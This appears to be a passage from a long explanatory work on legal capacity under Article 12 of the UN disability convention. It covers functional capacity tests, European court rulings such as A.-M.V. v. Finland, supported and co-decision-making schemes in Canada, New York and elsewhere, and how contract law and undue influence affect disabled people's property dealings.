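These points show that functional tests have an unequal effect, but not yet that they discriminate unlawfully. *Article 12 CRPD* adopts the legal scholar Sandra Fredman's definition of indirect discrimination, which requires equal treatment, a disproportionately exclusionary effect and no acceptable justification. The European Court of Human Rights found indirect discrimination in the Czech Republic, where IQ tests used to choose children for special schools selected a disproportionate number of Roma children.

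Deciding whether a test is discriminatory seems to require asking whether it is justified. An eyesight test for drivers also excludes mainly disabled people, but few would call it discriminatory, because a driver has to be able to see the road. An abolitionist could answer that the Convention's definition of discrimination refers to effects and does not mention justification. But if unequal effect were enough, the eyesight test would have to be abolished too.

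Defenders of functional tests must therefore show that making a valid contract or refusing an operation requires understanding, as driving requires sight. They must also show that assessors can measure that understanding, and that support would not serve the same purpose with less loss of freedom.

Minkowitz shares the Committee's doubts about measurement, and adds that the result of an assessment depends partly on differences in outlook between the assessor and the person assessed. She also argues that a finding about "functional capacity" affects legal capacity. If a notary, banker or doctor refuses to act on a woman's decision because she "lacks capacity", she has lost the power to make that decision.

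She is right about what a failed test does, but this does not show that the loss is never justified. To show that, abolitionists need to explain what should happen when someone has been offered support and is still about to come to serious harm.

### When support does not prevent harm

Doctors have been especially critical of General Comment No. 1. The title of a 2015 article by Melvyn Freeman and others in *Lancet Psychiatry* accuses the Committee of "reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights". Some psychiatric patients and disability organisations have also argued for functional tests of decision-making in mental health law, which they see as an improvement on existing rules that often allow compulsory treatment on the basis of diagnosis and risk.

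Somebody else must decide for a person who is in a coma or has very severe dementia. A common objection is that a treaty cannot sensibly forbid substitute decisions when they are sometimes unavoidable. This goes too far, because the fact that others must sometimes choose does not show that they must choose according to the person's best interests, that a court must take away the person's legal capacity, or that the arrangement must cover people who can say what they want.

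*Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights* makes a different argument for substitute decisions as a last resort, based on the principle that human rights are indivisible. The right to legal capacity is one among many, and social and economic rights matter as much as civil and political ones. If respecting a person's choice would destroy their other rights, Article 12 may allow or even require someone else to decide.

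One of the book's examples is Alex, a 30-year-old man with an intellectual disability who refuses dental treatment. His fear of the dentist stems from childhood abuse. Without treatment he will lose all his teeth and live mostly on pureed food, although eating well with other people is one of his great pleasures. He seems to think his teeth will heal by themselves. His counsellors have already tried to calm his fears and persuade him.

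On the indivisibility view, Alex's health and social life count alongside his refusal, but the view alone does not rank them. Many people without disabilities neglect their teeth, and their right to health does not entitle a dentist to treat them by force. The argument also needs the premise that Alex's misunderstanding makes his refusal count for less. That premise is again a functional test, and it raises the same questions about discrimination.

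Abolitionists also face a difficulty, because most people think it right to stop somebody from jumping off a tall building. Piers Gooding, who defends universal legal capacity, acknowledged in 2015 that the principle raises "troubling moral dilemmas". That year, he and Flynn proposed relying on the legal doctrine of necessity, which can excuse emergency action that would otherwise be unlawful, and writing it into law in terms that apply to everybody.

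Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake later suggested allowing intervention when anyone, disabled or not, faces a risk of imminent and serious harm to their life, health or safety. Their rule would permit pulling someone back from a ledge, but not forcing food or medication on them.

Minkowitz objected that this scheme lacks a principled distinction between the bodily rights it protects and those it lets the state limit. Dhanda asked how it differed from the old system. One answer is that a rescue is a single act that leaves the person's legal position unchanged, while a guardian can decide for years. But the proposal still allows the state to override a person's will sometimes, and it would not help Alex, because losing his teeth over several years is serious harm but not an emergency. An abolitionist has to accept that he may lose them, as anybody else might.

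The principle also affects criminal law. Minkowitz writes that "legal capacity entails responsibility for one's acts and choices", and the Committee has told states to stop declaring defendants not responsible because of a disability. Paul Appelbaum and Michael Perlin, two American critics, fear that abolishing the insanity defence would send more people with mental disabilities to prison. Defenders of abolition reply that a successful insanity defence often leads to compulsory detention and treatment, sometimes for longer than the prison sentence would have lasted.

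### A young man who wanted to move north

In *A.-M.V. v. Finland* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the Committee's position in a dispute over where a disabled man could live. The Court decides cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, but uses other international agreements to help interpret it.

A.-M.V., born in 1990, is a man with an intellectual disability. From the age of ten he lived with foster parents near his home town in southern Finland. In 2006 they moved with him to a village in the north without permission from the child welfare authority. The authority removed him the following year and placed him in a children's home in his home town. In January 2009, when he was 18, his former foster parents took him north again, saying he had decided to live with them. Social workers arrived with the police the next day and brought him back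 against his will.

A Finnish court then gave him a mentor with power over his property, and over personal matters whose significance he could not understand. He accepted that he needed one. But in February 2011 the mentor, an official at the local legal aid office, decided that he should stay in his home town, against his wishes. She pointed to his relatives there and to better opportunities for education and work. He could visit the north on holiday. He asked the district court to let someone he chose take over decisions about his home and education.

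The district court refused. A psychologist had assessed his decision-making skills as those of a child aged six to nine. In the north he would have had to travel 15 kilometres by taxi and 70 kilometres by bus to school, and the same again to get home. The court also thought that he was easily led and that his wish might really be his foster parents'. It held that because he did not understand the decision, the mentor was neither required nor allowed to follow his wishes and had to decide according to his best interests.

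The appeal court agreed by two votes to one. The dissenting judge pointed out that the man's foster mother was the only adult he had ever had a long and safe relationship with. He knew what living with the family was like, even if he could not foresee everything the move would involve. Since the two possible mentors were equally competent, the judge would have appointed the one the man trusted.

At the European Court, the campaigning organisation Mental Disability Advocacy Centre argued that his will and preferences should take precedence. The judges treated the UN Convention and General Comment No. 1 as relevant and found that Finland had interfered with his private life, but ruled unanimously that the interference was justified. They reasoned that it served to protect his health, which they took to include his well-being. The mentor could decide for him only because he did not understand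 this particular matter, and the Finnish courts had heard him in person and considered expert evidence. In the judges' view, the decision was based on how his disability affected his understanding, not on his status as a disabled person.

The judgment uses the language of Article 12(4) but applies a weaker standard. Article 12(4) requires safeguards to ensure that measures "respect" a person's rights, will and preferences. The European Court was satisfied because the Finnish proceedings had ensured that these were "taken into account". A judge can take a person's wish into account and still overrule it, as happened in this case.

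The judges also relied on the fact that, under Finnish law, having a mentor does not formally remove anybody's legal capacity. That was of little use to A.-M.V., since the police had already fetched him back once and his mentor's decision still stood. The judgment quotes the Committee's definition of substitute decision-making with the original "and". Under the corrected wording, the mentor's duty to follow his best interests would be enough to meet the definition. The judges also did not ask how often a Finnish court examines whether an adult without a disability understands a move to a remote village, though the argument about discrimination in effect would require that comparison.

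In Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A clash of rights (models)*, a barrister who had co-written the Essex Autonomy Project's report called the ruling a "direct rebuff" to the Committee. He noted that the judges had taken almost exactly the approach his report had recommended. A reader replied that "well-being" sets a very low threshold for interference, much lower than preventing serious harm. In *A.M.V. v. Finland*, Cojocariu (2017) called the judgment "frustrating" and said that independent living had proved "a bridge too far" for the court.

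By the time of the ruling, A.-M.V. had a flat, a job and a girlfriend in his home town. The government said he was happy and had not discussed moving for a long time. He said he had stopped talking about moving because there was no point, and that he still wanted to live with or near his foster mother.

### European rulings before and since

The judgment fits a wider pattern. In *AN v Lithuania*, decided in 2016, the European Court had cited Article 12 but accepted protective measures that are necessary, proportionate to the person's degree of incapacity and tailored to their circumstances. In *Delecolle v France*, which Strasbourg Observers (2018) describes, a man under a partial form of guardianship needed permission to marry. The court found no violation, partly because he had limited legal capacity and the law could therefore restrict his right to marry. The court thus took for granted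 the restriction that the Committee wants to abolish. Judge Nußberger dissented strongly on whether the interference was proportionate.

The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter when nobody has assessed the person individually. In 2021 it found no violation in two cases, from Denmark and Spain, in which people under guardianship had lost the right to vote because they lacked decision-making capacity. But in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022), it ruled in favour of a man who had lost that right automatically when he was placed under partial guardianship, without a judge examining whether he was able to vote.

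The European Court of Human Rights went further in *E.T. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2024, final in February 2025), finding that Moldova had discriminated against a woman whom a Moldovan court had declared totally incapacitated. The order covered every aspect of her life indefinitely, without regular reviews, and she could not bring a case to recover her legal capacity. The state could not have imposed such an order on any other category of people.

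The last of these reasons is close to the Committee's argument about equality, and the court's official summary uses the Committee's term "substitute decision-making regime". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A Strasbourg shot across the bows for the MCA 2005* argues that the ruling has consequences well beyond Moldova, including for the English Mental Capacity Act. But the violation concerned total incapacity, and the ruling did not overturn *A.-M.V.*, so a narrow, regularly reviewed order might well be upheld.

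European states therefore have two standards to meet. *Promoting Autonomy in Adult Guardianship Measures* (Schuthof, 2025) compares the guardianship laws of 28 European jurisdictions with both. Finland shows how much the standards can differ. The European Court accepted its Guardianship Services Act in 2017, but in 2025 the Committee criticised Finland because reforms to the Act had not done enough to replace substitute decision-making with support, according to the International Disability Alliance. The European Court does not enforce the UN Convention, and neither the Court nor the Committee can overrule the other.

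A 2026 UK Supreme Court ruling comes closer to the Committee's position on one point, though it concerns confinement, not guardianship. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), the court held that people who lack the mental capacity to decide about their home and care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty. A resident's acceptance of a care home can now have legal effect without a functional test, but it also takes the resident outside the European Convention's protections for people deprived of their liberty.

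## How support arrangements work

Most help with decisions involves no paperwork. Laws on supported decision-making give such help legal effect, though how much varies. Under some laws, a court only has to take the help into account before it finds somebody incapable. Under others, a supporter has the right to sit in on a meeting with a doctor, or a landlord has to honour a decision made with support. In a few places, a decision may not be legally valid unless a second person agrees to it.

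### Circles without paperwork

An informal support circle is a group of relatives, friends or neighbours who help a person make decisions. Anybody can have one. The person chooses the members, nobody signs a form, and the arrangement ends when the person stops asking or the others stop helping. The members have no legal powers, so a hospital can refuse to discuss test results with them.

Informal help can affect a person's legal position where legal capacity depends on a test. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until "all practicable steps" to help them have failed. In Canada's Northwest Territories, a court considering guardianship must ask whether the adult can understand the relevant information alone "or with assistance", according to a Law Commission of Ontario survey of Canadian laws from about 2014. For example, a woman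 who can follow a lease only when her sister explains it clause by clause could pass the test under either rule, but would fail if she were assessed without her sister's help.

Some of the organisations that advised the commission were wary of making such support more formal. Informal arrangements cost little and can change from week to week, and a legal scheme might bring lawyers and officials into the lives of families who had managed without them. But a bank or a surgeon usually wants to know who made a decision and who is responsible for it, and an informal group of supporters has no document to show them.

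### British Columbia's representation agreements

An adult in British Columbia can appoint a representative by private agreement, without going to court. The province's Representation Agreement Act sets an unusually low threshold. An adult can make an agreement with the standard powers even if they are incapable of making a contract or handling their routine finances. Anybody judging whether the adult is able to make the agreement must consider all the relevant factors. The Act gives four examples:

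- The adult makes it known that they want somebody to start or stop deciding for them, or helping them to decide.
- They have likes and dislikes, and can show what they think of other people.
- They realise that signing, changing or cancelling the agreement affects who takes decisions about their life.
- They and the representative trust each other.

A man who cannot explain what a mortgage is may still appoint his aunt under a support agreement if he makes it clear that he wants her help and trusts her. The same factors apply if he later wants to change or revoke the agreement. If his abilities decline, the agreement can continue.

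The representative may help the adult make decisions or make them on the adult's behalf. Some people think the adult has to choose one of these roles for the representative when making the agreement. Others read the Act as creating a single flexible arrangement, in which the representative does more or less depending on the decision. The representative's powers cover paying bills, receiving a pension, investing, health care, legal services and admission to a care home.

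The Law Commission of Ontario places representation agreements between supported and substitute decision-making. The adult has chosen the representative, which meets one of the objections to guardianship raised by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. But if an aunt chosen as representative moved her nephew into a care home because she thought it would be good for him, regardless of what he wanted, she would be acting on his best interests, as a guardian might.

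Lawyers have been slow to accept these agreements. Originally a lawyer had to validate each one, even though a client could meet the Act's threshold without meeting the ordinary legal test for instructing a lawyer. The province dropped the requirement, but adults who want legal advice before signing still face this difficulty. Even so, adults registered 989 agreements with Nidus, a voluntary registry, between 2006 and 2009, and 70 per cent of the agreements covered money. People aged 19 to 29 made the most, followed by those aged 80 to 89.

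Yukon, in north-west Canada, has a more limited version that covers only certain financial matters. It ends after three years, or sooner if the adult's capacity declines, so it is little use to somebody with Alzheimer's disease. Yukon had about 30 of these agreements when the commission surveyed the law. Some helped adults receive and manage compensation for having attended Canada's residential schools for Indigenous children, when neighbours were likely to know the money was coming.

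### Agreements that leave the decision with the person

Yukon and Alberta also let an adult sign an agreement that gives a supporter no power to decide. The supporter can collect information, explain it, help the adult communicate a decision and try to make sure others carry it out. The decision is legally the adult's own. In both places, the adult must understand the nature and effect of the agreement before making it. Yukon's agreements can cover money, while Alberta's cover only personal matters such as health care. One of Alberta's aims was to let a trusted relative see confidential medical information.

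Under Yukon's law, if the adult makes a contract on a matter covered by the agreement without first consulting the supporter, the contract may be declared void. This rule is hard to reconcile with leaving the adult in charge. It could help an adult who signs up for an expensive phone plan on her own, but a shop that knows the rule may refuse to deal with her unless her supporter is there.

Texas passed the first supported decision-making law in the United States in 2015. About 15 states and the District of Columbia had followed by August 2022 (Bailly, *Supported Decision-making and Supported Decision-making Agreements*, 2022). Most of the early statutes described supported decision-making, set out what an agreement should contain, required third parties to accept it, and protected those who relied on it in good faith (Glen, *Supported Decision-Making from Theory to Practice*, 2020). The Texas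 law includes a form for people to fill in. States differ on who may make an agreement, who may be a supporter, and what formalities are required.

Largent and Peterson (2021) explain in *Supported Decision-Making in the United States and Abroad* that before signing a support agreement, the adult usually works out which areas of life they want help with and what kind of help they need. Signing raises the question of how someone who needs help to make decisions can validly decide to enter the agreement.

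Largent and Peterson argue that different decisions require different abilities. The law already accepts that a dying patient who cannot weigh up a treatment may still be able to say who should decide about it. Most people know whether they trust their sister, even if they could not follow a surgeon's account of the risks. This reasoning works for many people, but it still requires some minimum ability. A man in a vegetative state cannot make a support agreement, and Largent and Peterson conclude that somebody else will have to decide for him. The Committee would object to even this requirement, because it says that support must be open to everyone without a mental capacity assessment.

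### Facilitated agreements in New York

New York tested a way of making support agreements before it passed a law on them. Kristin Booth Glen, a former judge who had handled guardianship cases, directed the pilot. Under Article 17-A, the state's guardianship law for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, a diagnosis is enough to start a case, and a court can order only plenary guardianship. Schools, doctors and other parents press families to apply when a disabled child turns 18. Glen had heard dozens of versions of the warning that without a guardian, the young adult might die in an emergency room because nobody could consent to treatment. She calls this false, because state rules already let relatives consent for people who receive disability services.

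In January 2016 a consortium led by Hunter College in New York City won a five-year, $1.5 million state grant for a pilot called Supported Decision-Making New York. The pilot had one part for people at risk of guardianship and another for people already under it, who could afterwards ask a court to end the guardianship. Both groups went through the same three phases with a facilitator, a trained volunteer who reported to a mentor after every meeting.

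In the first phase, the facilitator got to know the disabled person and asked what decisions they already made. Many early participants were young adults living with their parents, and they often couldn't think of any. The facilitator might then ask who had picked out their shirt. Together they worked through four questions: which areas of life the person wanted support in, who they wanted it from, what kind of support they wanted, and how they wanted to receive it, for example in person or by phone.

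In the second phase, the facilitator met the chosen supporters, and the disabled person chose whether to attend. Supporters were often accustomed to protecting the person and deciding for them. They had to accept that they would now help with decisions they might think unwise, including risky ones.

In the third phase, the person and the supporters negotiated a written agreement. The facilitator drafted it from a template and revised it until everybody was satisfied. The mentor then commented on it, and two lawyers on the project's staff gave final approval. Everybody, including the facilitator, signed it at a ceremony.

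The template resembles a power of attorney so that judges will find it familiar. Disabled advisers asked for the person's name to be in large type. They also worried that a service provider might refuse to deal with someone who chose to decide alone, so the template makes clear that the person does not have to use the support. The support people asked for varied widely. One person wanted help with speaking in groups, and another with "education as a life-long learner".

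Facilitation took an average of 9 to 12 meetings of about an hour each, according to Bailly. With monthly meetings, a person would need most of a year to reach an agreement. Only ten people had signed one when Glen wrote in 2020, but she thought facilitation was essential. Her project kept the agreement template private so that people would not use it without facilitation.

New York's 2022 statute adopted much of this. It presumes that every adult can make an agreement unless they have a guardian. The adult must enter the agreement voluntarily and understand that they are making it with their chosen supporters. The agreement must list the areas and kinds of support, and the adult and all the supporters must sign it before a notary or two other adults. Section 82.05 of the New York Mental Hygiene Law requires supporters to respect the adult's decisions even if they think a decision is against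 the adult's best interests. Supporters must also give written notice if they intend to resign. The adult can change or revoke the agreement if they understand that they are doing so.

An agreement can be informal, or a facilitator can review and sign it, as the definition in the New York State Assembly's *NY A08586* sets out. Third parties have to honour decisions only under a facilitated agreement, according to New York State's *N.Y. Mental Hygiene Law Section 82.09*. A landlord could ignore an informal agreement between two sisters, for example. Facilitation gives the landlord some assurance that nobody pushed the disabled sister into signing, but it also makes her right to have her decision honoured depend on whether the state can find her a facilitator.

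The first pilot had struggled to recruit volunteers. The state's Office for People With Developmental Disabilities funded a second from 2022 to 2025, according to *Supported Decision-Making*, a presentation by two of the project's staff (Cornachio and Ivery, 2024). The second pilot paid facilitators by the hour through about 30 contracts with disability services, lawyers and others. About 95 per cent of facilitation took place on Zoom, according to the Westchester Institute for Human Development's slides, *Building Statewide Capacity for Supported Decision-Making* (2025).

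In March 2026 New York launched paid facilitation as a permanent service. AIM Services, a non-profit in Saratoga Springs, won the contract to coordinate it, according to OPWDD's *AIM Services, Inc. to Deliver Supported Decision-Making Model*. WAMC's *AIM Services will lead Supported Decision Making in New York* (2026) reports that the contract is worth nearly $8 million over five years. Dwight Joyner, who uses supported decision-making, told the station that he could now make his own meals and have relationships "without somebody telling me I can't".

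OPWDD's tender requires AIM Services to provide facilitation itself and advise independent facilitators. AIM Services' job notice, *Supported Decision-Making Mentor*, shows that mentors still supervise the facilitators. The state received no other bids, according to Open Minds' *New York OPWDD Awards $8 Million Contract To Expand Supported Decision-Making Model*, so the service depends heavily on one organisation. In *Honoring People’s Autonomy Through Supported Decision-Making*, OPWDD's commissioner, Willow Baer, promised that every New Yorker with a developmental disability who wanted facilitation would be able to have it.

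It is less clear whether third parties have to honour the resulting agreements yet. The statute takes effect 90 days after OPWDD's regulations appear in the state register or OPWDD adopts them, whichever is later. OPWDD was supposed to issue them within a year of the law's passage, but its 2025 tender still described them as proposed. A 2026 copy of the law, *N.Y. Mental Hygiene § 82.15*, still carries the note about the delayed start. The regulations cover only adults eligible for OPWDD's services, so someone with schizophrenia but no developmental disability would have to wait for another agency to issue rules.

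### Decisions that need two people

A co-decision-maker has more power than a supporter. In Alberta and Saskatchewan, a court appoints the co-decision-maker, and the adult makes certain decisions jointly with that person. Ireland has since adopted its own version.

Alberta's courts can make an order only for an adult whose capacity is significantly impaired but who could make the decisions with guidance and support. The court must also be satisfied that less intrusive measures would not be enough, that both people consent and that the order is in the adult's best interests. Alberta's orders cover only personal matters, while Saskatchewan's can also cover money. Alberta left money out partly because it feared confusion over who could sign for what.

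The co-decision-maker must go along with the adult's decision, and sign any document it requires, if a reasonable person could have made that decision and it is unlikely to cause a loss to the adult's property. The Law Commission of Ontario notes that, in practice, the role may amount to giving advice and then helping to carry out what the adult wants. But a contract signed by only one of them may be voidable, meaning that a court could set it aside.

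That last rule makes it hard to count co-decision-making as support in the Committee's sense. An adult who could once make a binding contract alone needs somebody else's signature, so the law has taken away part of their legal capacity. The test of what a reasonable person could decide also applies only to adults under these orders, while everybody else may make unreasonable contracts.

When the law reform commission in the Australian state of Victoria consulted the public, people preferred ordinary supporters to co-decision-makers. They thought the partnership would be unequal and that the co-decision-maker might end up making the decisions. The commission replied that a joint decision at least requires the adult's participation. Two Australian scholars, Terry Carney and Fleur Beaupert, doubted that co-decision-making would pass what they called the "corner shopkeeper's understanding" test.

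### People without a trusted supporter

Support agreements and co-decision-making work best for people who already have somebody they trust. People seem to have made little use of Yukon's support agreements, partly because some adults had no suitable supporter.

In Sweden, most good men are relatives of the person, according to the Law Commission of Ontario, but lawyers, accountants and social workers also take the role, sometimes for several clients. The state pays if the person cannot afford to. A routine appointment takes two or three weeks, and the judge needs only about ten minutes to write the order.

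### Bach and Kerzner's three statuses

In 2010 Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner proposed a law for Ontario with a place for nearly all these kinds of help. Nobody could lose their legal capacity under it, but people would exercise that capacity in different ways, depending on their status. The Law Commission of Ontario, which had commissioned the work, describes three statuses:

- **Legally independent:** The person can understand the relevant information, appreciate the consequences of a decision and communicate it, with help if they want it.
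- **Supported:** At least one other person knows them well enough to discern their will or intention from how they act. Supporters help them make and communicate decisions on that basis.
- **Facilitated:** Nobody in the person's life can discern their will and intention. A facilitator acts for them, following the best interpretation of their will and preferences. The person can name the facilitator in advance in a planning document, or a tribunal can appoint one.

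The facilitator in Bach and Kerzner's model has a very different job from a facilitator in New York, who helps set up an agreement and does not act for anyone.

The threshold for supported status is low. Someone who knows the person must reasonably be able to see in their actions an intention, a memory that is coherent over time, and some ability to communicate these. A person can gain supported status through a planning document, or their prospective supporters can apply for it. A monitor can be appointed to oversee the arrangement.

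A person's status depends partly on who is around them. For example, a man who does not speak might push away photographs of a residential home when his mother shows them to him, then fetch his coat to go back to his own house. If she knows from years of living with him that this means he wants to stay where he is, he has supported status. If she dies and nobody else can understand him, he moves to facilitated status, even though he has not changed. He can move back if a care worker learns to read his gestures over the next year. A woman recovering from a stroke might instead move from facilitated to independent status because her abilities have returned.

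The scheme still uses some functional testing. Legally independent status depends on whether a person can understand and appreciate a decision. This is close to Ontario's existing test, but someone who failed it would keep their legal capacity. Having a tribunal appoint a facilitator is also hard to reconcile with the Committee's definition of substitute decision-making, as corrected in 2018, because someone other than the person has chosen the facilitator.

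Support arrangements also raise the question of who is responsible for a bad decision. If a woman with supported status signs a ruinous contract and the decision is treated as entirely hers, she bears a loss she may never have understood. Some writers think her supporters should share at least the moral responsibility unless they distanced themselves from the decision. Yukon protects a supporter who disagreed with the decision and advised against it, which gives supporters a reason to speak up but leaves the loss with the adult.

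### Ruth decides whether to move flat

Ruth, a fictional woman with an intellectual disability, rents a flat ten minutes' walk from the café where she works. A flat becomes free in her best friend's building across town. It costs $150 more a month, and she would have to take two buses to work.

Suppose first that Ruth's sister Anna helps her informally. They list what Ruth needs to find out: the deposit, what the rent includes, how much notice she must give on her old flat and whether the move would affect her benefits. Anna phones the landlord while Ruth listens. They try the buses one morning. Anna explains the lease in plain words and lays out a month's wages in cash to show Ruth what would be left after the rent. Ruth says she is lonely in the evenings and wants to move. Anna writes this down for Ruth to keep, though no record is required. Only Ruth signs the lease. Anna can say so if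 she thinks the move is a mistake, but Ruth can still go.

If the landlord doubts that Ruth understands the lease, Anna has nothing official to show him. A facilitated agreement like New York's would change little before the landlord raised doubts, but it would name Anna as Ruth's supporter for housing. Once the statute is in force, the landlord would generally have to accept Ruth's decision.

Now suppose a Saskatchewan court has appointed Anna as Ruth's co-decision-maker for her home and her money. They collect the same information and Anna explains it the same way, but this time both sign the lease to record a joint decision. A landlord who knows about the order will insist on Anna's signature, because a lease signed by Ruth alone might be voidable. Anna should sign even if she would prefer Ruth to stay where she is, since plenty of reasonable people pay more to live near a friend. But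 Anna could argue that an extra $150 a month is a loss to Ruth's property, and Ruth might have to go back to court to find out whether that is right.

If Anna is Ruth's guardian, with power over where Ruth lives, Anna decides what to find out and how much to explain to Ruth. She chooses the home and signs the lease in Ruth's name. She may also have to account to a court for Ruth's money, though WIHD says Article 17-A guardians in New York do not have to do so regularly.

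Anna might still take Ruth on the buses, lay out the cash and do exactly as Ruth asks. The Law Commission of Ontario found that many relatives with legal power to decide act more like supporters, and it heard concerns that supporters can start making the decisions themselves. Ruth's move could look much the same under all three arrangements, but the law treats them differently if Anna says no. Under guardianship, Ruth then has to stay where she is unless she can persuade a court to intervene. To end the guardianship under Article 17-A, she has to prove that she does not need a guardian.

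A guardian with narrower powers could stop Ruth too. Largent and Peterson quote a guide by the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organisation run by autistic people, which uses the example of finding somewhere to live. Even if the guardian controlled only her money, Ruth would still need the guardian's help to pay the rent.

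## Contracts, banks and protection from exploitation

Article 12(5) requires states to ensure that disabled people can own property, control their finances and borrow on equal terms with others. Limiting guardianship achieves only part of this, because a sale or loan also requires another party's agreement. A buyer who fears that a court will later cancel the contract may refuse to sign it, and a bank may refuse to release the money. Rules that reassure buyers and banks can also make it easier for a dishonest supporter to cheat the person they are helping.

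### Irene sells her house

Irene, a fictional widow of 78, owns a house in an American state with a supported decision-making law. Since a stroke, she has needed more time to understand documents and figures. She has signed an agreement naming her son Paul as her supporter for housing and money. She wants to sell the house and move near her sister. A couple offers $400,000, most of which they will borrow from a bank.

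Paul can explain the offer to his mother, Irene, and tell the couple what she has decided. He cannot sign the contract or the deed for her, though he could if she had given him a power of attorney over the house. The couple need Irene's own signature and need to know that it will be legally binding.

They can learn from the support agreement who Paul is and what kind of help Irene wants, but it does not show that Paul explained this offer honestly or that Irene understood it. They may also be unable to tell whether the agreement is still in force. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, 2021), a critical review of the first American statutes, points out that these agreements last until the person revokes them, so a supporter Irene had dismissed could keep using an old copy.

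The couple's main worry is ordinary contract law, which applies whether or not anyone has a guardian. Glen's *Not Just Guardianship* sets out the rules in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. A person can cancel a contract if mental illness or "defect" left them unable to reasonably understand its nature and consequences. They can also cancel it if they understood the deal but could not act reasonably in relation to it, and the other side had reason to know of their condition. The first rule can apply even if the other side noticed nothing wrong. New York's highest court applied the Restatement's approach in *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969), a case about a woman whose severe mental illness had affected her choice of retirement benefits.

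Selling land can be harder still. Glen wrote in 2020 that New York's property law let anybody transfer land "other than a minor, a mentally retarded person, or person of unsound mind". In 2005 a New York appeal court set aside a deed because hospital records showed that the owner had been delusional when he transferred the property. A support agreement does not remove the risk that a court will set aside a deed on such grounds.

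A later guardianship case could also undo the sale. A New York judge who appoints a guardian for someone under the state's general adult guardianship law may cancel contracts and transfers that the person made while incapacitated, even though the law presumed the person competent at the time.

Irene may also have trouble finding a lawyer to handle the sale. Professional rules in New York let a lawyer take "protective action" if a client with diminished capacity is at risk of substantial harm and cannot adequately act in her own interest. Protective action can include asking a court to appoint a guardian. According to Glen, lawyers can also refuse the work, and anecdotally they often do.

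### Must buyers and banks accept the agreement?

American laws on support agreements differ on whether a buyer or bank has to rely on one. Four of them, as Kohn describes the law in March 2021, show the range:

| Place | When can a buyer or bank refuse to rely on the agreement? | What does the law protect from liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The law lists no exceptions | Good-faith acts in reliance on the agreement |
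| North Dakota | When there is cause to believe the supporter is abusing, neglecting or exploiting the person, or when the buyer or bank knows the agreement is invalid or has ended | Good-faith reliance |
| District of Columbia | When there is substantial cause to believe the person needs protective services | Good-faith acts in reasonable reliance |
| Indiana | The law allows reliance but does not require it | Good-faith reliance and good-faith refusal |

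A duty to rely on the agreement means that somebody dealing with Irene cannot disregard her decision merely because Paul passed it on. The couple still do not have to buy the house.

Texas's rule helps Irene if the bank is prejudiced and Paul is honest. But if Paul answers every question for her while she looks at the floor, the bank has no listed ground for refusing. Under Indiana's rule, a cautious bank could refuse every support agreement, and Irene would have no claim against it as long as it acted in good faith. North Dakota's exceptions seem a better compromise, although a bank clerk may find it hard to judge a family after one meeting.

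Glen thinks it "imperative" that legislation require third parties to accept supported decisions, and she would relieve them of liability for relying on agreements in good faith. Without such legislation, a person may make a decision that nobody acts on. Kohn objects that immunity takes away a claim the disabled person would otherwise have had. Such immunity traditionally covered people who volunteered to help a stranger, but some supported decision-making statutes extend it to professionals who already owe the person a duty of care.

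Immunity may also protect the couple less than it seems. It prevents them from being sued or prosecuted, but a court could cancel the sale without holding them liable, and they would still lose the house. In Yukon and Colombia, buyers have another reason for caution, because a contract may be open to challenge if the person made it without the agreed support.

### If Paul lied about the price

Suppose a second buyer had offered $450,000, and Paul told his mother there were no other offers. He wanted a quick sale so that she could lend him money. The couple knew nothing about this and have paid for the house.

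Under the Restatement, someone deceived into a contract by an outsider generally cannot cancel it if the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the deception, and has paid. The couple therefore keep the house, and Irene has to claim her loss from Paul. If the couple had bribed Paul to hide the higher offer, Irene could cancel the sale, and immunity would not protect them because it requires good faith.

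If Paul was honest but Irene did not understand that she was selling her home, she might be able to cancel the sale even though the buyers had done nothing wrong. The Restatement limits her right to cancel where the terms were fair, the buyers did not know of her condition, and undoing the sale would be unjust, for instance because they have rebuilt half the house.

What Irene can recover from Paul depends partly on the state. In Texas a supporter is a fiduciary, so he must be loyal to her, avoid conflicts of interest and not act in his own interest. Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island require supporters to use the care people ordinarily use in similar circumstances. North Dakota exempts supporters who act in good faith from liability unless they are grossly negligent or reckless, or intentionally do wrong.

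Paul's lie would break any of these rules. But if he had left the letter with the higher offer unopened, Irene might have a claim in Alaska but not in North Dakota. Indiana tells supporters to act diligently and avoid conflicts of interest, but exempts them from liability for anything they do in good faith. In Kohn's view, this exemption effectively cancels the duty. Some advocates have opposed stricter duties because they fear fewer people would agree to be supporters.

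### Five warning signs and a presumption

Paul could also get what he wants without lying, by pressuring his mother. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says undue influence occurs when the interaction between supporter and supported person shows signs of "fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation". The Committee adds that everyone is at risk of such influence, but that the risk may be greater for people who rely on others' support to make decisions.

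In contract law, undue influence depends on the relationship between the parties and how one obtained the other's consent. The Restatement defines it as unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the victim, or whom the victim can reasonably trust to protect their welfare. English courts presume undue influence if a person trusted someone with their affairs and then made a deal with that person that ordinary motives do not explain. The other side must then show that the person acted freely, for example after taking independent advice.

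These definitions can lead to different outcomes. For example, Irene might adore Paul and cheerfully agree to sell him the house for half its value. She is not afraid of him, and he has not lied to her. None of the Committee's five signs is obvious, so someone checking only for them might allow the sale. An English court would probably ask Paul to prove that she had decided freely.

The Committee's account of undue influence covers decisions that involve no contract, such as giving up a friend because a supporter disapproves. But it does not specify who has to prove the influence or what happens to a sale once it is proved, so states still need their own rules on both.

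For the Committee, contract law's version has the advantage of applying to everybody. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), most of the claimants were wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. The House of Lords told banks how to protect themselves, chiefly by having a solicitor explain the risks to the wife without her husband present. A bank could require Irene to get the same advice when her money is going to Paul, without asking about her stroke.

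### Losing control of money without a guardian

A disabled person without a guardian may still have little control over their money. In *Kirshtein v. AmeriCU Credit Union* (2009), a New York appeal court held that a signature transferring investments such as shares is ineffective if the owner lacks mental capacity, even if no court has declared the owner incompetent or appointed a guardian. A relative who wants the transfer to go ahead then has a strong reason to ask for guardianship.

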